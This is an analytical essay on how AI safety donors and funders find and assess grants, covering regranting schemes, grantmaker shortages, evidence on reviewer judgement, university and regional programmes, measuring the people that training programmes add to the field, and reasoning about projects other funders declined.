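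*Closing the LTFF* gives some of the lead manager's personal reasons for stopping. The manager found that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy were often the most exciting, but also created the most legal risk for the charity behind the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager had begun to avoid some of them because of the trouble they caused. Someone looking at a list of the fund's grants would not see this.

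Open forms also attract a lot of applications. grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 in its first round, which had $1 million to give. It screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. If the endorsements were sound, the round had more good projects than it could fund, which is the opposite of Coefficient's problem.

A request for proposals also reaches people the funder does not know, but only those doing work the funder has already decided it wants. It can also be slow. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two AI safety calls in May 2026. It had promised decisions by the summer but had announced no winners by November.

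Recruiting founders takes the most staff time per dollar, because a grantmaker has to design the organisation as well as find someone to run it. lukeprog says that much of Coefficient's success in recruiting founders has come from people outside its immediate networks, so a search by a large institution can find people whom regrantors would never meet. A commenter with some experience of starting organisations doubted that this is worth the effort, because a vision is hard to pass on and anyone able to carry it out is usually busy with something just as useful.

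SFF's speculation grants are a form of regranting attached to its slower main rounds. About 40 people, called speculators, can each approve grants from their own budgets, which total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Speculators therefore decide most of what the main round's recommenders see, and an applicant who interests none of them has little chance of being funded there.

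Lightcone Commons uses a variant in which it gives invited grantors a budget to spend immediately, then repays them from the first money that the next round awards to the same project. This lets grantors who spot good projects keep spending. But it repays them for predicting what the evaluators will like, so a grantor who backs something that only they understand gets nothing back, even if they are right.

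None of these programmes seems to have published a success rate. The totals show how much money went out, and the funders chose the success stories themselves.

### Who should go first

Larks's yearly reviews of the field relied mainly on published research. Larks admitted that this favoured older organisations, but thought that was right for a donor without close ties to the people involved. Larks argued that newer organisations should get a larger share of their money from people who know them closely. As an organisation builds a record that outsiders can check, it can turn to larger pools of less expert donors, much as a start-up moves from early investors to the stock market.

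Zvi Mowshowitz gives donors similar advice, saying that the best places to give are where they have local knowledge. The harder a project is for others to understand, the more eager a donor who does understand it should be to fund it. If a project is visible to everyone and still needs money, other funders have chosen not to fund it in full. But if a donor knows that others haven't funded a project because they've never heard of it, the lack of funders is not a bad sign.

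At the end of 2024, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Open Philanthropy was large and short of staff, so it could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals and anything urgent. Smaller donors could be what Todd called "angel donors", who find promising organisations and pass them on to Open Philanthropy to expand.

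The role has changed since then. BlueDot, SFF's speculators and the new Transformative AI Fund all make small grants, some within days, and BlueDot introduces the projects it seeds to Coefficient and Longview. Someone in Berkeley with a clear proposal for $30,000 can now send it to several funders, so p is probably high and an angel adds mostly speed. Angels are still valuable for people who don't apply anywhere, perhaps because they don't think of their work as AI safety or have never heard of these funds. A donor meets such people through work or study and can suggest a grant to them.

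### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

Coefficient admits in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that it was "too slow" in funding technical safety research, to which it committed about $50 million in 2024. Berger gives two main reasons. The first is that Coefficient had trouble hiring qualified senior people, including a failed search for an outside leader for the work. The second is that its earlier grants had been disappointing and it didn't notice quickly enough that better AI models were making this research more productive. In early 2025 it invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical work.

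JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has supported this kind of research since September 2023. Zhang runs it almost alone, has no application form, and distributes money from several donors. An early profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, reports that the fund had raised more than $10 million and spent $7 million. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the total raised has since roughly tripled and that the fund has committed to more than 150 grants. Zhang's Manifund page lists a $13,000 stipend for an American doctoral student to move to Britain for a temporary job in the government's technology department, the kind of job that may be gone in three months.

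Neither of the causes that Berger names applied to Zhang's fund. Zhang didn't need to hire a senior researcher before starting, and had no lessons from disappointing earlier grants to unlearn. But the case is weaker evidence than it seems that small funds have better judgement, because Coefficient had been funding technical safety research for years and its mistake was to expand too slowly. In 2024 alone, Coefficient committed several times what Zhang's fund had spent by the time of the early profile. Even if a small fund notices a change first, it may be far too small to make up for a large fund that hasn't noticed.

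Outsiders also can't check how good Zhang's choices were. Manifund estimates that the fund gave about $15 million in 2025, but its grants database itemises only 9% of what the fund has given over its lifetime.

### The shortage of grantmakers

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year, or about $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell had low confidence in the headcount, which took 20 minutes to estimate, and got 70 to 90 people with a wider definition. According to Manifund, Coefficient alone had 43 people on AI-focused teams by November.

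Hazell and lukeprog both say that good grants go unmade because there are too few grantmakers. They have seen the queue of potential grants, which few others have, but both were also trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers.

Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors who backed Timaeus, tested the claim with rough arithmetic. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 assess grants, each assessor covers 28 people, or about three ten-person organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and many grants are renewals. He asked what he was missing.

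A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with everyone who could be working on AI safety if they had funding. Much of the job is bringing those people in, which takes longer than renewing a grant. This is a fair answer, but Abramovitch made the good point in response that if the field has plenty of money and too few projects, some grant assessors would do more good by starting projects themselves.

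Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient needed so many specialists when SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions. He argued that if quick judgements work, Coefficient could make them too, and if they don't, SFF should stop. lukeprog declined to discuss the five, but gave general reasons why a good organisation can still have a funding gap. The organisation may be able to spend more money usefully but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, or it may be waiting for a review. SFF's recommenders only respond to applications, while Coefficient wanted most of its new staff to develop strategy and recruit founders.

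If that is right, the shortage is mainly of people who can create projects, and Coefficient could ease the rest of the shortage with little effort. Larks suggested Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant, so that SFF's recommenders could fund the groups that were only waiting in a queue. Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't just investigate less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that grantmakers across the field were already doing so.

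In *Closing the LTFF*, LTFF's lead manager, who was not writing for the other managers, argues that the field lacks people who notice important things that others have underrated, and that a shortage of "evaluator hours" is not the largest obstacle to spending billions well. The manager considers full-time grantmaking a poor way to become such a person, so LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations.

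A more radical reply, from an entry in a Manifund essay competition, is to pay for results. A funder names an outcome and a price, and anyone may try to achieve it. The Ansari X Prize, for example, offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. As long as an individual decides on every grant, a funder can place more money only by adding staff. In 2025 three people on Coefficient's technical safety team assessed more than $140 million in grants. Tripling their number would help for a while, but not if the money grew tenfold.

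Prizes suit some of this work. SFF is offering $5–20 million to whoever starts a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another's security. Judges can tell whether an inspection took place. Progress in making AI safe is much harder to define in advance, and a badly chosen target would attract work that meets the rules without making AI safer. Prizes also pay only at the end, so one could not have covered Hoogland's rent in 2023 while he found out whether an idea was any good.

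Regranting avoids part of the problem because it uses the spare time of people who already know the field. Forty speculators can each look in a different place. But each of them still decides one grant at a time, and $20 million is 2% of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

### Whether selectors can spot talent

This assumes that somebody can tell which unknown applicants will do well. AI safety funders have published almost nothing on this, so the best evidence comes from science funding.

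Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2008, comparing expert panels' scores for the proposals with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Among funded grants, those with scores one standard deviation worse had 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The pattern held among researchers with similar publication records, institutions and career stages, so the panels knew something that a CV didn't show.

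Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) looked only at the 102,740 of these grants that the panels had placed in the top 20%, and found that the scores were a poor guide to which would be productive. The two results are consistent if reviewers can tell strong proposals from mediocre ones but can't rank the strong ones. An AI safety fund that accepts one application in 18, as grantmaking.ai did, is trying to choose among strong proposals, which is the harder task.

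In a smaller experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications under realistic conditions. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so this experiment too tested how well reviewers rank strong proposals. A fund whose reviewers disagree this much about strong proposals could screen out the weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery, with little loss.

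Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared funding people with funding projects. They studied 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds a person for at least five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually funds a defined project for a shorter period.

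The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. That would be a good trade-off for a fund that, like the Transformative AI Fund, expects a few grants to produce most of its results.

Mowshowitz recommends giving reliable people money without conditions, and says his blog exists because of such support from anonymous donors. The Hughes study gives this limited support, because the institute gave its scientists more money as well as more freedom, and chose people who had already excelled. The study is therefore better evidence for giving long grants to researchers who have done good work than for giving them to strangers. A small first grant is a cheaper way to test a stranger. Hoogland's first grant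 funded six months of work to answer a question.

### Friends and good talkers

Funders who rely on personal knowledge tend to know people in their own circles best. Larks worried that donors who bet on individuals overfund skilled talkers and members of their own social circle, and thought even donors with close knowledge should pay more attention to past results. Larks also suspected some funders of favouring the San Francisco Bay Area, and had a mild preference for projects elsewhere. When lukeprog gave four examples of grantmakers Coefficient had hired early in their careers, a reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

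The Timaeus grant is open to this objection. Mentoring Hoogland gave Hubinger the information, but it also gave him a reason to want Hoogland to succeed. Anyone who learns about an applicant this way runs some risk of favouring them.

Li (2017) measured the effects of reviewers' bias and expertise at NIH. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers favoured applicants they were close to, but they were also better at telling which of those applicants' proposals were good. Overall, their expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, so excluding these reviewers could have made decisions worse. However, citing someone's work is a weaker tie than friendship, and NIH reviewers sit on a panel with colleagues who can disagree, whereas a regrantor decides alone.

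Even an unbiased regrantor can only choose among people they know. Suppose 100 people unknown to other funders could use a grant and ten of them would do excellent work. A regrantor knows 20 of the 100, including two of the ten, and would approve 60% of the excellent people and 10% of the others. A stranger reading applications would approve 40% of the excellent people and 20% of the others.

| | Grants made | Excellent people funded | Share of grants that go to excellent people |
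|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantor, choosing among 20 acquaintances | 3.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Stranger, reading all 100 applications | 22.0 | 4.0 | 18% |

The regrantor's dollars do more than twice as much good, yet 8.8 of the ten excellent people get nothing. A second regrantor who knows a different 20 people could double the number of excellent people funded at the same rate of success, while one with the same friends would hardly help. A platform choosing its next regrantor should therefore consider whom each candidate knows that the current regrantors don't, and accept someone slightly less expert who works where the current ones have few contacts, such as in Seoul or in a hospital.

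Having a budget can also make what people tell a funder less reliable. Once people know that someone gives out grants, they start pitching in ordinary conversations. Mowshowitz says that Tallinn set up SFF largely so that he wouldn't have to make the decisions himself and could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted his money. Hazell found that most applicants were fairly honest, but had to learn to recognise the few who weren't. Many Anthropic employees will face this problem from spring 2027, and Mowshowitz advises staff at AI companies to exchange information with colleagues they trust.

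Publishing grants helps limit favouritism, since anyone can see who gave to whom. A regrantor can also say how they know the applicant and ask someone outside their circle to read the proposal before the grant is paid. For a $10,000 grant, that reading might take an hour. For a founder asking for $150,000, it could include a call to someone who has worked with the founder and has nothing to gain from the grant.

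## Organisations that reach people others do not

Some organisations already work with students, professors or officials whom AI safety funders rarely meet, and a grant can pay them to bring some of those people into the field. A donor can therefore fund talented people in Seoul, or in a hospital, without meeting them in person. But a university group has to follow the university's rules, and a programme that recruits in one small country may soon have met everyone there who is interested. Many organisations claim to reach people whom the field would otherwise lose, but few can show it.

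### University groups

The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. By 2021 it also had people at Princeton and Cornell. CHAI publishes far more than most safety groups and has closer contact with mainstream machine learning research, but donors have to accept that its academics choose their own topics and that some of their work has little to do with catastrophic risks. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists CHAI among the academic groups that alumni of the training programme have joined.

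*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post by a doctoral student, argues that universities have plenty of senior people who can train junior ones, which the rest of the field lacks. Professors also teach hundreds of students and can apply for government money. A graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation is worth $53,000 a year, according to Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the research firm Arb. A donor who helps a student win one gets several years of research while paying only for the help.

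According to the post, though, academics also face a lot of paperwork and pressure to publish quickly and conform. This can make safety research harder to recognise. In 2021, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere published a paper on AI systems that learn by imitation. They explained in a forum post that it was about mesa-optimisers, trained models that develop goals of their own. The term does not appear in the paper, perhaps because of its academic reviewers.

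Administrative decisions harmed the institute much more than publishing norms did. The faculty that oversaw it froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in 2021 the institute could not show its finances to potential donors. The faculty later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. Donors who looked only at its research would have missed the biggest risk to their money, and a larger grant would not have reduced it.

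GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, left the institute in 2021 because it wanted more independence from the university and its founder, Allan Dafoe, was moving to DeepMind. It would probably have needed a new home by 2024 anyway. It lost some of the prestige of the Oxford name, but it can still attract people and place them in jobs. In 2025 it took its largest-ever group of year-long visitors and opened a London office, according to its annual report. Alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute that year, and it planned to expand in Washington.

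A group that stays inside a university can pay someone else to handle some of the bureaucracy. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, has done this since 2017. It buys equipment and software for university groups, gives them an account for taxis and hires experts to help with their research. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups in 2024, noting that its services would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Funders can also split a grant between a university and BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $775,000 to Berkeley and about $59,400 to BERI for the InterACT lab, so about 7% of the money went through BERI.

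In January 2022, BERI asked 58 people at the groups it worked with what would have happened without its help, and 28 replied. On average, they said 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened and another 54% would have been slower or taken more effort. If the 30 who didn't reply would all have answered 0% to the first question, the 35% average would fall to about 17%. That would still be a good result for a service that costs little compared with the research it supports. By 2026, BERI had spent over $33 million and supported more than 150 groups and projects, some of which use it as their legal home.

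### Who should solve well-defined problems

One popular view is that the AI safety community has a comparative advantage in choosing problems and making grants, and academics in solving problems that have already been defined. Its supporters point to ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest to identify what they show. A University of Toronto team won in 2012 with a neural network called AlexNet, which helped start the current boom in AI. On this view, the safety community should set similar problems and leave academics to solve them.

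Critics reply that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers, was well defined for years, yet most of the progress came from Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also think academia is too slow and rewards whatever research current systems make publishable. Defenders answer that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities.

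Both sides are arguing about absolute advantage, meaning who does the work better. By Ricardo's reasoning, academics could be slower than Olah's team at everything and still be the right people for well-defined problems. A cryptographer who spends a year on AI safety gives up a year of cryptography, which a safety donor may not value much. If Olah spends that year on the same problem, the field loses a year of work from one of the few people who can see what it should study next. The argument fails if it takes an expert nearly as long to define a problem properly as to solve it, and some of the hardest problems in AI safety may be like that.

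Which way people move also matters. A grant that leads a professor to work on safety adds someone to the field, but moving a safety researcher from a non-profit to a doctoral programme does not. Some of the critics expect that researcher to get less done after the move.

The 2020 post tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety by accident, through work on related problems such as making AI systems reliable. It put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, estimated how much of their work was relevant, and counted that work as 20% as valuable as dedicated safety research. It concluded that academics probably contributed about as much as the dedicated field, to within a factor of about ten. A sceptical reader thought the dedicated field did about 70% of the valuable work.

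These estimates may be far apart. Suppose 2,500 of the academics did relevant work in 2019, when about 110 dedicated researchers published something. At 20% each, the academics would be worth 500 dedicated researchers. If the reader was right about the 70%, they would be worth about 47, or 2% each. Neither percentage applies to a professor whom a funder pays to work directly on safety.

### The Alignment Project

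The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds research on making AI systems do what people intend through its Alignment Project. Its call for proposals invited experts from many fields who "may have never considered this topic before". The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers then chose 60 (*UK AISI's Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

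The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They are applying the same tools to AI systems, including to study what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method meant to make what a model learns easier to predict. The research also covers cryptography and computational complexity, the theory of how hard problems are to solve.

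OpenAI added $7.5 million (£5.6 million) in February 2026, helping to bring the total to £27 million. Business Today reported that OpenAI's money would not influence which projects won, and that the company wanted some research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. With an average grant of £450,000, the gift would cover about 12 projects. OpenAI also needed almost no time to assess projects, because UK AISI was already choosing them. Funders with more money than staff could support other programmes in the same way.

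The project can get replies from professors who would ignore a small charity, because a government institute runs it, and it also offers computing power and advice from the institute's own researchers. But not every grant adds someone to the field. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, also won a grant and was already working on AI safety. Professors also have other research, so it would be better to count the time they spend on safety than to count them as new people. UK AISI could publish how many of the 60 teams were new to the subject, and check in 2028 how many are still working on it.

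In February UK AISI said that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. By August it had closed the programme to applications and said that a similar one was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to run other academic grants. Newcomers whose grants run out may therefore need another funder to stay in the field.

### Regional and national programmes

Distance and language also keep people out. MATS expects most participants to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. ML4Good runs free, eight-day residential courses in technical safety and in governance, which are much easier to fit around a job. According to *Spring '26 bootcamps*, it planned courses in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada with local organisations. These partners may know who is good and which officials to invite, though some also need local funders.

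A regional programme can run out of suitable people before it runs out of money. ML4Good gives the example of a course that gets 100 applications and runs with the 15 people who meet its standard, though it would have taken 25 if enough had qualified. More money for places would not have helped that course, but money for recruitment might. Trained people may also leave the country. This matters little if a researcher moves from Warsaw to London, but a programme meant to put someone in the Polish civil service fails if that person leaves.

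This year Coefficient asked for proposals from groups that help people into high-impact careers in any of its cause areas. It had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474. Many of the strongest applicants came from outside effective altruism, the movement that many AI safety funders grew out of, and Coefficient had not known about several of them. The most common grants went to career programmes in countries such as Sweden, Israel and Estonia. Coefficient judged these programmes by how many people they could move into high-impact careers for the money (Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026)).

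Few regional programmes publish results. Talos, a fellowship for people going into European AI policy, reports that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) work in the field. That figure comes from a donation appeal, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment includes the full cost of each outcome, its survey's response rate and an estimate for people who didn't reply. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good hopes to add one for its next cohort.

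### Counting the people added

For an organisation that recruits or trains people, a simple stand-in for V in the added-value formula is

people added = people who end up in the work − those who would have got there anyway

Here is an invented comparison of a famous programme with an obscure one.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4 million | $1 million |
| People trained | 100 | 60 |
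| Stay in the field | 70 | 15 |
| Would have come anyway | 50 | 2 |
| People added | 20 | 13 |
| Cost per person added | $200,000 | About $77,000 |

Programme B adds people to the field at less than half Programme A's cost per person, even though only 25% of its alumni work in the field, compared with 70% of Programme A's. This is because hardly any of the Programme B alumni who work in the field would have entered it without the programme.

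But A is the better choice if the people it adds do, on average, more than 2.6 times as much good as the people B adds. One exceptional person could be enough. If 19 of A's 20 people do as much good as B's and the other does as much as 40 of them, A has in effect added 59 people, at about $68,000 each.

A also helps the 50 who would have come anyway. If A gets them into the field a year sooner, giving them five useful years instead of four, that is worth another 12.5 people and cuts A's cost to about $123,000 each. To match B this way, A would have to make each of the 50 about 64% more useful.

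Someone also has to pay these people afterwards. Holton and Yagudin put the cost of supporting a researcher at about $80,000 a year, based on past grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Over five years that adds $400,000 a person, which brings the totals to $600,000 for A and $477,000 for B. A is then the better grant if its people are more than 1.26 times as good as B's. If governments or companies pay the salaries instead, A's people still have to be more than 2.6 times as good. A donor who expects to go on supporting the people a programme trains should therefore care more about quality than a donor who expects someone else to hire them.

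Thomas-Walters also points out that a programme adds nobody if its graduate takes a job that an equally good person would have filled. If A's 20 people all took jobs, but employers could have filled half of those jobs with equally good people, A adds only ten. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found addressing this at all is the careers group 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

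This is most likely to be a problem in junior jobs. Weronika Żurek, whose work the audit cites, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and thinks the field has a greater shortage of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. One professor who can supervise five newcomers may therefore be worth more than several extra newcomers. But a fellowship also saves employers time by showing them which candidates are good, and counting only the people added leaves out that benefit.

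### What the programmes publish

The best-known figure comes from MATS, which reported in a call for applicants to its ninth programme that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave the figure as about 80% of alumni, with no graduation date (MATS). By September 2026 its website listed 75%, and 631 participants since late 2021. The figure may have fallen only because recent alumni have had less time to find jobs. Coefficient Giving cited the 80% as an example of what philanthropy can achieve.

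All of these percentages correspond to the 70 in Programme A's column, the people who stay. Nobody has published the number to subtract, which is how many would have been in the field anyway. Suppose 75% of the 631 stayed. MATS added about 158 people if half of the 631 would have been in the field without it, and about 32 if 70% would have. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants, and people selected from such a competitive pool would often do well without it.

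MATS received replies to its 2024 alumni survey from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, many of them independently. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who did not reply were also working on it. Among respondents, 78% said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this result is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers. The survey also found that 30% would have come without a stipend, which suggests that many of them were already determined to work in the field.

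Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who runs the research group Apollo, says Apollo would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland, another alumnus, thinks something like the research agenda behind Timaeus would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. He also credits Manifund's regrantors with saving months, so a donor comparing the two programmes could count the same months twice.

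*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 replies, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. 32 people mentioned better skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV when asked how MATS had helped. A stronger CV may only help one applicant beat an equally good one.

AI Safety Camp, where teams work with a mentor on a research project for a few weeks, has the estimate closest to a count of people added to the field. Holton and Yagudin, whom the camp commissioned to assess it, traced 101 participants from three online camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI beforehand but did so later, not counting their camp project. Eight of these, or 8% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and the camp had plausibly changed their careers. In a separate survey, four of the 24 people who replied called the camp pivotal,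 which is 17% of the replies but under 2% of everyone who had taken part.

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher added. That is far less than the cost under either invented programme, but the camp reaches people earlier, when they still need a lot of training. The assessment did not measure how good the new researchers were, and the eight might have started publishing anyway. Yagudin had also attended the camp, though Holton did the investigation independently.

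| Programme | Published result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of alumni work in the field | Website |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have worked in the field | Recruitment posts |
| Talos | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months | No definition or method given |
| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% of participants are added researchers | Outside assessment |

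None of the 17 programmes in the audit, including these five, has published a comparison group. Two gave a response rate for their surveys, and one gave the full cost of an outcome. None had announced beforehand what it would count as success. Thomas-Walters, an evaluator from outside AI safety, also noticed that the richest programmes tended to share the least information. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

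Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times and never published the results. If so, Coefficient may know much more about whether MATS works than the audit suggests. But a small donor deciding between MATS and an unknown programme in Nairobi still has only the 75% figure to use.

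### A fair comparison

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, a method called regression discontinuity. If a programme accepts everyone who scores 70 or more, people who score 69 and 71 are probably very similar. If those with 71 are far more likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the likely reason. The scores already exist, and researchers can find most people's jobs and publications online. A programme would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, and should publish only group results.

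The method works best when scores near the cut-off are weak predictors of who will do well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another unsigned analysis, found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the differences in mentors' later ratings of participants. But mentors rated only people who got in, so this finding doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

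Most programmes are too small to make this comparison alone. Suppose 70% of those who just got in are working in the field, compared with 50% of those who just missed. Even a simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If 60% of those who just missed were working in the field, it would need about 350 in each group. MATS, one of the largest programmes, put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, so it would have to combine applicants from several years. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

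Some people who narrowly miss MATS will join another fellowship. Comparing them with MATS participants would then show how much better MATS is than the alternatives, and MATS might look useless even if both programmes work well. A donor deciding whether to support MATS still needs this comparison, because those alternatives exist. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether the field should have fellowships at all, so researchers should record which other programmes each person attended.

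ML4Good objects that comparing applicants near the cut-off would miss the people who matter most. It runs a course of 15 mainly for the best three participants, who are never near the cut-off and who it thinks often achieve more than the other 12 combined. This is a good reason not to judge a whole programme by the comparison. But if a donor pays for ten more places, those places will go to people near the cut-off, so the comparison shows what the donor's money would buy.

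A lottery among strong applicants would give better evidence. Kidd opposes one for MATS because mentors volunteer their time and choose whom they work with, and because he thinks very powerful AI is too close to risk a weaker cohort. Neither objection applies to looking up what happened to people who applied in 2023.

Programmes could still analyse the data privately and publish only flattering results. To prevent this, they should announce what they will measure before anyone sees the data, and have someone look up each applicant's career without knowing whether that applicant was accepted. They could also ask a sample of employers who was second choice for the job and how close the decision was. Coefficient is already considering common standards for the career programmes it supports. It could make sharing this data a condition of its next round of grants and pay for the analysis, which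 would cost far less than one year of MATS.

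## Telling an overlooked opportunity from a rightly rejected one

A training programme may have no large backer because no funder has heard of it, or because several funders studied it and thought it was poor. In both cases p, the chance that another funder would pay, is close to zero, although an overlooked programme may be worth a lot and a rightly rejected one little or nothing. The main danger of looking for grants that nobody else will make is therefore funding projects that others were right to reject. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Other funders have already funded many of the good projects, so those still looking for money are worse, on average, than all those that first sought it.

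### Why nobody else is paying

A project may lack funding because a rule bars other funders from supporting it, because they never looked at it, or because they looked and declined. A rule against funding lobbyists excludes good and bad lobbying groups alike, so it tells a donor nothing about any particular group. The same is true if no other funder has read the proposal. But if someone competent investigated a project and turned it down, a donor has reason to think less of it.

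Outsiders often can't tell whether a funder overlooked a project or rejected it. In a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), someone asked why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had not funded projects that one of the fund's grantmakers ranked among the best of recent years. The questioner doubted that Open Philanthropy had missed them, because the fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka replied that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions, so he expected the two funders to choose differently. He also thought Open Philanthropy wasn't set up to handle so many grants on top of its own. If he was right about the workload, Open Philanthropy had never properly considered some of these projects.

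A refusal can also have more to do with the funder's budget than with the project. LTFF's managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund raised its approval threshold from an average of 2.0 to 2.5 up to 2.9. A project that averaged 2.7 would have received a grant before the change but not after it.

When AI Safety Camp appealed for money to avoid closing, one commenter put the chance that funders had declined "for some good reason" at over 30%. In a later discussion, *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, someone replying from the camp's side dismissed most of the suggested changes as speculation and invited funders to get in touch. Unexplained refusals hurt applicants as well as donors, because applicants can't fix problems they haven't been told about.

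### How much three refusals matter

Suppose 30 out of 100 projects are good, and a funder approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The funder pays for 18 good projects and 14 bad ones, which leaves 12 good projects among the remaining 68, or about 18%. If a second funder and then a third judge the remaining projects independently and with the same accuracy, they leave about two good projects among 38, or 5%.

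After *n* independent refusals,

chance that the project is good = 0.3 × 0.4ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ)

"Independent" means that, among projects of the same quality, knowing one funder's decision doesn't help to predict another's. If the second and third funders follow the first, the three rejections reflect only one judgement, so *n* is 1. If rules barred all three from funding the project, none of them judged its quality, so *n* is 0.

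The last column below shows what happens if the donor then assesses the project, is as reliable as the other funders, and likes it.

| Why three funders did not pay | Chance that the project is good | Chance after the donor's own favourable assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Each looked and declined independently | 5% | 14% |
| All three relied on one shared judgement | 18% | 39% |
| Rules barred all three | 30% | 56% |

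A donor who likes a project is probably wrong about it if three funders independently refused it, but probably right if those funders could not consider it.

Three independent funders miss only two of the 30 good projects, while three who share one judgement miss 12. A donor hoping to find wrongly rejected projects should therefore look where funders take their opinions from one another.

Often the donor knows only that nobody has funded the project. If three independent funders each had a 50% chance of having looked at it, the chance that it is good falls from 30% to about 17%, close to the figure after a single definite refusal.

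These approval rates are invented, and more accurate funders would change the result a lot. If a funder approved 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, a single refusal would cut the chance that the project was good to under 5%. A donor therefore needs to know roughly how well each funder judges this type of work, as well as how many declined.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some bad projects can do harm as well as waste money. A clumsy lobbying campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law, and Congress rarely repeals laws.

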